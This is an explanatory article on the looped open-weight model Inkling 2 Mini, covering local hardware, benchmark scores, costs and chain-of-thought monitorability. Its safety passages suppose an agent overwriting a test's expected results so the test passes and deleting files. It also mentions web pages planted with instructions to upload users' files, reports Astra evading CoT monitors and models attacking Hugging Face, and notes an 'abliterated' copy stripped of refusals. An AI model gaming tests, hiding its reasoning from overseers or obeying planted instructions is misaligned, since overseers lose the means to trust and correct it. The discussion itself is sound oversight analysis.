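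Most laptops don't have enough memory for a million tokens of context. The weights and a separate 16-bit cache for each pass would need about 53 GB, more than a 48 GB MacBook Pro has. Storing the cache in 8 bits would cut the total to about 36 GB, which fits but leaves little memory for large programs. A 32 GB Mac with 6 GB free after the weights and the operating system could hold about 180,000 tokens in a 16-bit cache. Unsloth uses 32,768 tokens in its example, enough for a few thousand lines of code, and recommends a shorter limit when memory runs low.

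The DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory, so capacity is less of a problem. Anand D N kept a 131,072-token limit while using 36 per cent of the machine's memory, with Qwen3.8-27B also loaded. RigBase has a DGX Spark result for a text of about 950,000 tokens, close to the model's maximum.

The DGX Spark took about 26 minutes to process the 950,000 tokens, at 598 a second, and then generated its answer at 18.4 tokens a second. With 200,000 tokens, it processed 1,693 a second and took about two minutes. Prompts go much faster than answers because the computer already has all the tokens and can process thousands of them with each batch of weights it fetches. Arithmetic then becomes the main limit, so a machine that generates answers quickly may still be slow to process prompts.

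The precision of the cache can also affect speed. At about 200,000 tokens, the DGX Spark wrote 47.2 tokens a second with an 8-bit cache and 28.3 with a 16-bit one. Reading twice as much data is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The 8-bit result is almost as fast as the machine's best in the same list, so reading that cache must take very little time, and doubling it should not add much. The program may use a slower method for 16-bit caches, which a software update could fix.

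### The flight simulator and the pixel town

The lab's researchers demonstrated the model on a plane, running it in airplane mode on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro and 48 GB of memory. The model wrote a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. Most of the published video plays at 15 times normal speed, which could mislead viewers about how fast the model writes if they miss the on-screen timer showing the real time.

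The claim of a few minutes is believable. At the 30 tokens a second measured on the Mac mini, the same chip would generate 9,000 tokens in five minutes, or about 900 lines of code at roughly ten tokens a line. That is enough for a simple simulator, and a draft model would speed up generation.

Most programming work is harder than this. A new program has no existing code to break, and simple flight simulators are common enough that the training text probably included many. Harder tasks also require far more output. Artificial Analysis reports that the Mini averages about 152,000 output tokens per task in the Intelligence Index, a combined score over many tests. At 30 tokens a second, one task would take about 84 minutes.

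Constantin reports a second demonstration in which one offline MacBook ran all 20 villagers of a pixel town that the model had also built. One copy of the model can therefore play many characters. They don't all have to act at once, and the load on the laptop depends on how much text the model writes for each one. If a villager needed 50 tokens to decide what to do next, a laptop generating 30 tokens a second could serve each of the 20 about every 33 seconds.

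Processing several villagers' requests together would shorten the wait, because the requests can share some of the reading from memory. On the DGX Spark, Anand D N measured a total of 195.7 tokens a second for four simultaneous requests, compared with 101 for one. Each request ran at about half speed, but total output almost doubled. This would also help a programmer who runs several agents on one computer.

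### Protecting files from a local agent

Thinking Machines Lab warns that speed on local machines varies and that the model may delete or overwrite files without asking when it uses tools. Running the model offline keeps code and documents on the computer but does not prevent this damage. An agent with permission to run commands can usually change anything the person who started it can.

An ordinary mistake could cause the damage. An agent fixing the order function might find that a test expects 20 but the code returns 25, then overwrite the expected-results file to make the test pass. Or it might delete a folder of old test data that contained the only copy of a customer's price list.

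The most reliable precaution is to limit what the agent can reach. A programmer can run it in a container or virtual machine, a closed-off environment inside the computer, with access only to a copy of one project. A bad command can then ruin the copy but not the owner's other files. The model server can stay outside this environment, since the agent only needs to exchange text with it.

Version control records successive states of a project, so the programmer can undo changes inside the project folder. The programmer should save a version before each job and keep a copy on another machine, because an agent that deletes the whole folder would delete the saved versions too. Version control can't recover files it never recorded, which often include local databases and settings.

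Many agent programs can ask for approval before they run a command. This works well for a short job, but a long one may involve hundreds of requests, and people soon approve them without reading. Local models make this worse because they are slow, and few people will watch for 84 minutes. It is safer to allow routine actions inside the container automatically and require approval only for anything that leaves it, such as sending code to a shared repository.

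A container doesn't stop an agent from damaging a live customer database if the agent has a password or access key for it, so the agent should get a test database or read-only access. An agent that browses the web can also read text written to manipulate it, such as an instruction hidden in a page to upload the user's files. Blocking internet access removes this risk when the job doesn't need the internet. In Unsloth's example, the model server accepts connections only from the same computer, and there is rarely a reason to open it to a wider network.

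Who made the copy also matters. One of the compressed versions in RigBase's RTX 4090 results is "abliterated", meaning someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. It runs at 59.7 tokens a second, against 57 for the exact copy on the same card, so a user choosing by speed alone could end up with a model that has lost some of its safety training.

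## Scores on coding, search and vision tests

Thinking Machines Lab compares Inkling 2 Mini with four other open-weight models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B are close to it in total size, but all three are dense. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 125 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. At the same precision, it takes nearly five times as much memory as the Mini.

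In a launch post quoted in らぼまる's *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026), Hugging Face counts the Mini ahead in 32 of 48 benchmarks. The count weights a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30, so the individual test scores are more informative.

### What the tests ask

The SWE-bench tests use real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. For example, if a shop's order function ignored the quantity, a user might report that three shirts cost the same as one. The model has to find the function among the project's files and fix it. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The fix earns credit only if all the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and all the tests that passed before still pass.

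SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these tasks, all in Python. Human reviewers checked them for fairness. Inkling 2 Mini solves 79.2 per cent. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, and the Mini solves 73.7 per cent. SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes, often across several files. The Mini solves 77.9 per cent of the Hard set in the second version of SWE-bench Pro.

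DeepSWE v1.1 consists of long programming tasks. The model works through mini-swe-agent, a simple program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The Mini resolved 48.2 per cent of the tasks.

BrowseComp tests web search with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question in this style might require the model to identify a novelist who grew up in a port town, taught at a school that later burned down, and won a prize in the same year as a certain poet. The model searches the web and gives a short answer, which a grader compares with the correct one. The Mini gets 76.0 per cent right.

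MCP Atlas tests how well a model uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Each request needs several tools, such as a database and a map service, and the model has to work out which to use and in what order. A grader checks the final answer against a list of facts it should contain. The Mini scores 82.7 per cent.

MMMU Pro has university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images, with up to ten possible answers per question. The Mini answers 74.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

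The Vals Index, from the evaluation company Vals AI, combines several tests of professional work, including programming and finance. The Mini scores 46.5 per cent on version 2.2.

The table below uses the lab's comparison, as reproduced in Local Model Watch's *Inkling 2 MiniのGGUF版が公開、1Mコンテキスト対応のMoEマルチモーダルモデル* (2026), except for the Mini's BrowseComp score, which comes from Local Model Watch's page on the variable-loop model. Scores are percentages except for the Intelligence Index, and a dash means the lab gives no score.

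| Test | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 24.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 (Hard) | 77.9 | 73.8 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 43.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 76.0 | 46.1 |
| Terminal Bench v2.1 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 43.4 |
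| BrowseComp | 76.0 | 61.6 | 78.9 | 63.9 | 37.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 82.7 | 77.3 | 67.7 | 75.5 | 54.2 |
| JobBench | 49.6 | 33.4 | 36.5 | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 42.0 | 44.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 28.4 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | 46.5 | – | 29.8 | – | – |
| Intelligence Index v5.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

The Mini's vision scores vary widely by task. According to Ollama, it scores 76.5 per cent on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests finding things on a screen, and 92.8 on OmniDocBench, which tests reading documents. Both skills are useful to an agent that operates a computer. But the Mini scores only 53.4 per cent on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles based on young children's skills. A model can do well on university questions partly by knowing the subject, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee that it sees simple shapes correctly.

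### Where Qwen3.8-27B is better

Qwen3.8-27B is the only one of the four that matches the Mini overall. The lab's comparison scores both models on 17 individual tests of coding, search and office work. The Mini leads on 11, Qwen leads on five, and they tie on one.

Some of the Mini's leads are large, including 14.4 points on BrowseComp and 13 points on Vibe Code Bench, where a model builds a working web application from a description. On PMPP-Hard, a test of writing faster programs for graphics processors, it scores 455.82 task-hours against Qwen's 262.50. Task-hours are the number of solved tasks, added up over a ten-hour run. Dividing by ten shows that, on average over the run, the Mini had solved about 46 of the 69 tasks and Qwen about 26. Solving tasks earlier raises the score, so some of the gap may come from the Mini's speed.

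The Mini's biggest percentage-point lead, 16.2 on JobBench, is less convincing because the variable-loop model scored much higher on the same test. This suggests that the result depends heavily on something other than the model's design.

Qwen does better on most of the other office-work tests. It leads by 6.4 points on AutomationBench-AA and also leads on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. In GDPval-AA, models produce work such as reports and spreadsheets, and a grader compares the results in pairs. Qwen has a chess-style rating of 1,427, compared with 1,319 for the Mini. On the usual chess scale, a gap of 108 points means the grader would prefer Qwen's work about 65 per cent of the time.

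These three tests have the initials of Artificial Analysis in their names because it developed or adapted them, while the lab probably ran many of the tests that the Mini wins. A lab knows the best settings for its own model, which could raise the Mini's scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vals ran Vibe Code Bench and the Mini won it easily. The type of work also seems to matter. The Mini is better at most programming and search, but Qwen is probably the better choice for writing a report.

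### Looking up what the model doesn't know

The Mini can store only a limited number of facts, and looping doesn't increase that number. Thinking Machines Lab says the model makes up for this "by efficiently using search and tools".

Suppose the order function has to convert prices with an obscure currency library. If the Mini hasn't memorized the name of the conversion function, it can search the library's files and read the definition. The name is then in the prompt, where the model can use it like any other text.

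BrowseComp gives an idea of how much searching can compensate for a model's small size. The Mini scores 79.0 per cent when it can summarise its earlier work to save space. The first Inkling, a far larger model, scored 77.1 per cent in July, according to a table published by Hugging Face, and it also had help managing long text. The second-generation training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to search well.

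Larger models also need to look up facts. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the larger Inkling 2 Small answers only 34 per cent of AA-Omniscience questions correctly.

Searching helps only if the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Inkling 2 Small does this better than Inkling-Small. It attempted 53 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions, down from 77 per cent, yet got slightly more of them right. When it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one 27 per cent of the time, down from 61 per cent. If the Mini behaved the same way, it would be more likely to search than to invent an answer, but these figures are for the larger model only.

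Stored knowledge also helps with the search itself. It lets a model search for a problem by its standard term, which leads to the right page sooner, and makes the model more likely to detect when a page on the subject is wrong.

The model cannot search the web offline, so users should not expect results close to its BrowseComp score. It can still search files on the disk, so it would help programmers to download the documentation for every library they use before going offline.

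### How much of a lead could be chance

The Hard set of SWE-bench Pro v2 has only 51 tasks, so a different selection of equally hard tasks could easily have produced a different score. If *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of this chance variation, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.779 × 0.221 ÷ 51) = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points

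About 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which here is 11 points either way. The Mini's score of 77.9 per cent is therefore compatible with a true value between about 67 and 89 per cent.

The calculation assumes a single run, but the lab must have averaged several, because 77.9 per cent of 51 tasks is 39.7, which is not a whole number. Averaging reduces the variation between runs but not the variation due to which 51 tasks are in the set, so the real margin is probably a little under 11 points.

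The Mini leads Qwen on this test by 4.1 points, or about two tasks. Comparing them directly is more reliable than their two margins of error suggest, because both models faced the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have helped both. Even so, a lead of two tasks is too small to show that the Mini is better. In the best case for the Mini, it solved every task that Qwen solved and two more. If the models were equally good, each of those two tasks would be equally likely to go to either model, and the same model would get both half the time. The Mini's leads of more than 30 points over the other three models are far too large to be chance.

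The Mini leads Qwen by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the same formula gives margins of 3.6 and 5.0 points, so neither lead is convincing by itself. The 6.0-point lead on DeepSWE would exceed the margin with about 530 tasks if the two models' results were independent, and with fewer if the models tend to solve the same tasks.

The coding results are somewhat stronger when taken together. The Mini is ahead of Qwen on DeepSWE and all three SWE-bench tests. If the two models were equally good, one of them would lead on all four only one time in eight. But Qwen is ahead on Terminal Bench v2.1, where models complete tasks on a computer's command line. These results suggest that the Mini is at least as good as Qwen at programming and may be slightly better.

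### How much the test set-up matters

Using more tasks doesn't correct for differences in test conditions. The agent program controls which tools a model has, how it receives the results, and what happens when the text gets too long. The lab notes that "Evaluation setups vary by model."

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the Mini scores 36.7 per cent with a simple agent loop and 42.0 per cent in the lab's main comparison. Qwen scores 44.2 per cent, which is 7.5 points above the Mini's lower score but only 2.2 above its higher one. Using the lower score could therefore overstate Qwen's advantage, because most of the 7.5-point gap could come from the agent program.

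On BrowseComp, the Mini scores 76.0 per cent without help managing long text and 79.0 per cent with compaction, in which it replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues. Nemotron scores 78.9, so compaction moves the Mini from 2.9 points behind to 0.1 points ahead. The lab uses the higher figure in its main comparison and mentions compaction only for the Mini. If the other models ran without it, the table above, which uses the Mini's lower score and puts Nemotron first, is the fairer comparison. The Mini outscores Qwen with either figure.

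Scores on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro are easier to compare across models, because the lab lists the same version of mini-swe-agent for all of them. In July, Raschka wrote about the first Inkling's results that small gaps between different set-ups "are hard to interpret".

The scores also apply only to the official weights. Local Model Watch warns that compressed versions may be less accurate, and Unsloth's token comparisons don't measure how many DeepSWE tasks its compressed versions would still solve.

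### Why 79.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified means little

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability for a long time, but it no longer separates models well. Muse Glimmer is only 3.2 points behind the Mini on it, compared with 43.8 points behind on the newer DeepSWE.

The Thinking Machines Lab model card for Inkling-Small lists scores of 80.2 per cent for Inkling-Small and 77.6 per cent for the first Inkling, the lab's July models. The Mini's 79.2 per cent falls between them, although it scores well above Inkling-Small on the Intelligence Index.

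The bugs and their fixes come from public projects, so a model may have read the answers during training. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in February OpenAI gave this as a reason for saying the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A high score now shows that a model can fix ordinary Python bugs, but not how much better one good model is than another.

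DeepSWE is more useful because its scores are much further apart, from 0.3 to 48.2 per cent in the comparison above. But as more models train on similar tasks, it could lose its value in the same way.

### What outside testers have found

Two evaluation firms have tested the Mini independently of the lab. Artificial Analysis gives it 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same score as Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, another open-weight model. On the Vals Index, the Mini scores 46.5 per cent and Nemotron scores 29.8 per cent. The Artificial Analysis result is the best evidence that the Mini and Qwen are about equally capable overall, because one firm ran a wide range of tests on both.

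The Mini's score of 20 can be compared only with other scores from version 5 of the Index. It is 7 points higher than the score for Inkling-Small, which has ten times as many parameters and came out less than four months earlier. Inkling-Small scored 40 on version 4.1 in July but only 13 on the harder version 5. The estimated 29 for Koi-4B, the small looped model from Nvidia's research, almost certainly comes from an earlier version, since the much larger Gemma 4 31B scores 4.4 on version 5.

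Users have also tested the model since its release. The results RigBase had collected by 25 November measure speed on home equipment, so they are useful for choosing a computer but not for checking the lab's accuracy scores. Anyone with the weights and enough computing time can repeat a public test such as SWE-bench Verified.

### The distance from the strongest models

The Mini is one of the best models of its size, but much larger models are well ahead. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, scores 28. None of these is near the top of the ranking, where one of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models took second place in November.

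The Mini scores well below Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, on hard programming tests. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the Mini scores 48.2 per cent on DeepSWE, compared with 72.1 for Inkling 2 Small and 77.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On FrontierCode v2.0, which grades changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them, the Mini scores 15.1 per cent, Inkling 2 Small 25.4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 28.5.

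The Mini is much closer on PMPP-Hard, where its 455.82 task-hours are about 92 per cent of Inkling 2 Small's total and 74 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's 616.39. It therefore seems unusually good at writing fast code for graphics processors, a narrow task where it can measure its progress by running the program.

The Mini scores 82.7 per cent on MCP Atlas, close to the 83.3 per cent that Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4* reports for Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models in July. But the Mini is still well behind on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude scored 95.0 per cent and the Mini left more than four times as many tasks unsolved. MCP Atlas probably contains few tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models.

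Terminal Bench v4.0 is so hard that small models solve few or none of its tasks. The Mini and Qwen both solve 5.6 per cent, and Gemma and Nemotron solve none. Artificial Analysis reports 13 per cent for Inkling 2 Small and 30 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its medium setting. A programmer would still need a much larger model for work this difficult.

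## Tokens, compute and cost compared with Qwen3.8-27B

Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B have the same score on the Intelligence Index, but Qwen generates fewer tokens to reach it. The Mini uses less compute per token, and when a company hosts it, it costs less and finishes sooner than Qwen.

### The two claims about tokens

Artificial Analysis found that the Mini averaged about 152,000 output tokens per Index task, 38 per cent more than Qwen's 110,000. This seems to contradict Thinking Machines Lab's statement that looping lets the Mini "reach the right answer with fewer tokens".

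Both can be true, because the lab compares one model at different numbers of passes, while Artificial Analysis compares two different models. The lab's evidence comes from the variable-loop model, whose chain of thought gets shorter with more passes even though the weights stay the same. The Mini and Qwen differ in size, training data and training method as well as looping. Suppose the variable-loop model plans a repair to the order function in 1,000 tokens with one pass and 700 with three, while Qwen needs 500. Looping would save 300 tokens, but the model would still use 200 more than Qwen.

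The Mini's long outputs probably come mostly from its training. Inkling 2 Small, which has no loops, averages about 150,000 output tokens per task, almost the same as the Mini. The July model, Inkling-Small, averaged only about 37,000, according to Artificial Analysis. Output therefore grew about fourfold in the second generation, before the lab released a looped model. Reinforcement learning could cause this because it rewards correct answers, and a model that keeps checking its work gets more answers right.

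Some of that checking is unnecessary. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes a version of the Mini that outside developers trained to stop rechecking answers it already has. Over nine tests, it used 43.1 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than the original, and its accuracy was 100.5 per cent of the original's. One easy task was to write a program that counts the items liked by enough of a user's friends. The original Mini misread a row in the example, got 3 instead of 4, recounted, and drafted the whole program in its reasoning before writing it out again. It used 778 reasoning tokens, while the modified model used 48. Both programs passed all the task's tests.

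If the same cut applied to all the Mini's output on the Index, its average would fall to about 86,000 tokens, well below Qwen's. That is a big assumption, since the figures are the developers' own and most of the tests ran only once. At a lower reasoning effort, the modified model also kept only 95.6 per cent of its accuracy. Still, the result suggests that the Mini's long outputs come from its training and that looping doesn't require them.

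The 38 per cent is also an imprecise measure of extra text. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Artificial Analysis uses the counts that each model's provider reports, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If one model splits `quantity` into two tokens and another keeps it whole, the first has a higher count for the same line of code.

### Less computation despite more tokens

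Artificial Analysis estimates computation by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens. For the Mini, it uses the 5.4 billion figure, which counts all three passes.

The table works out the product from the firm's published figures. Billions of parameters times thousands of tokens gives trillions of weight activations.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Output tokens per task (thousands) | Product (trillions) | Multiple of the Mini's product | Multiple reported by Artificial Analysis |
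|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 5.4 | 152 | 821 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 110 | 2,970 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 | 158 | 5,214 | 6.4 | 5 |

Qwen uses five times as many weights per token as the Mini, so it needs more computation to write its answers even though they are shorter. Calculated from the published figures, it needs 3.6 times as much, but the firm reports about 2.8 times. The firm's ratio for Nanbeige is also lower than the calculated one, by nearly the same factor of about 1.3. The difference therefore probably lies in the firm's total for the Mini, which would have to be about 1,050 trillion instead of the calculated 821 trillion. The reason is unclear.

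This product leaves out the tokens a model reads, and agents read far more than they write. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that Qwen read 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million over the whole Index, a ratio of about 77 to 1.

The input grows so large because an agent program may resend the entire conversation at every step, as The Decoder explains in a report on a larger Qwen model. If an agent takes 100 steps to repair the order function, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of code, commands and error messages, the conversation ends up 200,000 tokens long. By then, the model has received about 10 million input tokens in total.

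A server can avoid most of the repeated work with a key-value cache, and sellers usually charge less for cached tokens. At the lab's prices for the Mini, the 10 million tokens would cost about $1.52 without caching, but $0.18 if the server cached everything except the new text.

### Most of the bill is for reading

Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of an Index task at $0.59 for the Mini and $3.53 for Qwen. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price, then averages the results using each test's weight in the Index. It uses either the developer's price or the median across sellers.

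| Price per million tokens | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| Cached input | $0.015 | $0.10 |
| Output | $0.50 | $3.00 |

The Mini's 152,000 output tokens cost about 8 cents at $0.50 per million. The other 51 cents pays for input, which is enough for 3.4 million tokens if they are all new, or 34 million if they are all cached. The Mini writes 42,000 more tokens per task than Qwen, which adds only 2 cents directly, although an agent program may also send some of them back as input later.

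Output is a small part of Qwen's bill too, at about 33 cents. The remaining $3.20 would buy 6.4 million new input tokens or 32 million cached ones. At the Mini's prices, Qwen's tokens would cost between $0.54 and $1.02, depending on how much of the input was cached. Most of the sixfold saving therefore comes from the Mini's lower prices. At equal prices, the Mini might cost about 40 per cent less than Qwen or slightly more.

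Equal prices would be unrealistic, though, because Qwen needs about five times as much computation per token. Its prices are 3.3 to 6.7 times the Mini's, roughly in line with the difference in computation. But Qwen is also expensive for its size. The median prices for comparable open-weight models are much closer to the Mini's, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens. Sellers could cut Qwen's price without changing the model, although Qubrid AI charges slightly more than the Qwen prices above, at $0.58 and $3.45.

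Caching also affects the cost. Artificial Analysis uses the cache rates it currently measures on each service, so the same model can cost less from a seller that stores more of the earlier conversation. Buyers can estimate their costs better from their own mixture of tokens. For a single question with 2,000 new input tokens and a 1,000-token answer, output makes up more than 60 per cent of the Mini's bill, so unnecessary reasoning has a much larger effect on the total.

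### Nine minutes on the lab's servers

The Mini takes an average of 9.0 minutes per Index task, compared with 38.2 minutes for Qwen. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed of a hosted service. The implied speeds are about 280 tokens a second for the Mini and 48 for Qwen. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it described it as decoding time, the time spent producing tokens, which excludes the time a real job spends waiting for tests to run and web pages to load.

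Qwen's time has since fallen to 28.8 minutes because the services that run it got faster, raising its measured speed to 64 tokens a second. That cut the Mini's advantage from 4.2 times to 3.2 times. The Mini's architecture helps it write quickly, but measured speed also depends on the hardware and how many customers share it.

At its low reasoning effort setting, Qwen still takes longer than the Mini, at 19.7 minutes per task, and its score of 16 is lower than the Mini's.

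### A cheaper and stronger hosted model

The Mini compares much less favorably with GPT-6 Luna. At its maximum setting, Luna scores 28 on the Index, eight points more than the Mini, and costs $0.15 per task, about a quarter as much.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 13 | 37,000 | $0.20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 |
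| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | – | $0.15 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 150,000 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 31 | 99,000 | $7.77 |

Inkling 2 Small is also a strong alternative for Tinker customers. It costs twice as much per task as the Mini but scores 11 points more, and it still costs only a third as much as Qwen. Output token counts are a poor basis for choosing among these models, since Gemini 3.8 Flash uses a third fewer output tokens than Inkling 2 Small but costs more than six times as much.

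The hosted Mini is hard to recommend to someone who just wants good answers at a low price. It makes more sense for teams testing the model before running it locally, or for teams that have fine-tuned it on Tinker and want the lab to host the result.

### When to run the model locally

Privacy is the clearest reason to run the Mini locally. A law firm or hospital may have documents that it cannot send to an outside service. The Mini can process them on a laptop or on a shared server that the organisation owns. The agent program still has to avoid leaking the material, since a web search can reveal a client's name even when the model runs locally.

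A local model also works without an internet connection, as the lab's researchers showed on their flight. This is useful on a ship, in a secure laboratory or anywhere with an unreliable connection. The owner can keep using the same weights for years without depending on a hosting company, which might raise the price, change the model or withdraw it.

Open weights also let a customer change the model. *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) lists three tools besides Tinker that support reinforcement learning on the Mini: SkyRL, Miles and Nvidia AutoModel. A software company could use one of them to reward the model for passing the company's own tests. Caveman's modified version appeared within ten days of the Mini's release, and its developers published the new weights. Customers of GPT-6 Luna can't change that model's weights because they can only use it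 through a service.

Avoiding per-token fees is a fairly weak reason to run the Mini locally. Suppose a programmer pays $400 extra for a laptop with enough memory, and each Index task uses 2 cents of electricity. Each task run locally would save 57 cents compared with the lab's service, so the programmer would recover the $400 after about 700 tasks. At the 30 tokens a second measured on a Mac mini, those tasks would take about 41 days of continuous generation. Compared with GPT-6 Luna, the saving is only 13 cents per task. Recovering the $400 would take about 3,100 tasks, or 180 days, and the Mini's answers would usually be worse than Luna's.

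Running the Mini costs almost nothing extra for someone who already owns a suitable computer. It can work through a large batch of simple jobs overnight when they aren't urgent, such as labelling old support requests or writing missing documentation. A hosted model is better when a programmer is waiting for each reply, or when fixing a mistake would take longer than the time the model saved.

For someone running the Mini or Qwen on a local machine, the main burden is waiting time, and hosted prices don't matter. The Mini's theoretical speed limit is five times Qwen's at the same precision, so even with the extra tokens it uses, it could finish an Index task up to 3.6 times as fast. Someone who mostly needs reports and spreadsheets might still prefer Qwen and let it run overnight.

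## Whether looping makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor

After Inkling 2 Mini has worked on a project overnight, reading its chain of thought is often the quickest way to find out why it made a change. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, mainly by reading that reasoning. Looping is a concern because it lets the model reason more between tokens, where there is nothing to read.

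In the earlier example, an agent makes a failing test pass by changing the expected total from 20 to 25. If the agent writes that it can't find the bug and will change the total instead, an overseer who reads this knows to undo the change. If the agent reaches the same decision without writing it out, its chain of thought might contain only "updating the expected total", which looks like routine maintenance.

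The argument that looping weakens oversight has four steps:

1. A model can complete only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token, so on hard tasks it has to write down intermediate results.
2. People, or other models, can read those results and catch some bad behaviour.
3. Looping adds steps inside each token, so the model can do more before it has to write anything.
4. The written reasoning may therefore leave out more of what led to an action.

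The first two steps come from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper accepts that monitoring a model's chain of thought, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour. It also warns that the method may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab endorsed the paper, so the lab knew of this concern well before it built a looped model.

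There is good evidence for the second step. OpenAI found that overseers who could read a model's chain of thought did far better than those who saw only its actions and final answers. It also found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

The fourth step is the least certain, because a model that no longer needs to write something down may still do so. Experiments therefore have to measure both what a looped model can work out without writing it down and what it still writes.

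### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for the technique. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words.

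Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had recently led Redwood's investigation into a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

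Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. Pachocki said only that the computation depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth here means the number of computation steps that run one after another. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post and didn't confirm how many loops Astra makes.

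Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to, although it was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules.

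Many of the critics were more worried about the models that might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports a fear that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Kahn adds that companies have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, since competitors can train their own models on a chain of thought they can read.

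Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and disputed that it necessarily hides a model's reasoning. Looped models can still write a chain of thought, as Inkling 2 Mini does at length, so Kahn's description of a looped model whose only readable output is its final answer doesn't fit the Mini.

After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt asked for three further pieces of information, which *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces:

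- whether someone could easily run the same model with far more depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning
- whether its hidden reasoning was a large jump from earlier models
- whether the design made it natural to add much more depth in future models

OpenAI's customers can't investigate these questions directly, because they don't have Astra's weights. The variable-loop model lets anyone investigate them on a small scale.

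### A few passes compared with unlimited hidden reasoning

The main reply to the critics is that a fixed number of passes limits how much reasoning a model can do before it writes a token. Inkling 2 Mini performs 48 layer computations before producing each token, as does Inkling 2 Small, which has no loops. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, performs 96. If depth sets this limit, the Mini's three passes give it no more room for hidden reasoning than many ordinary models have.

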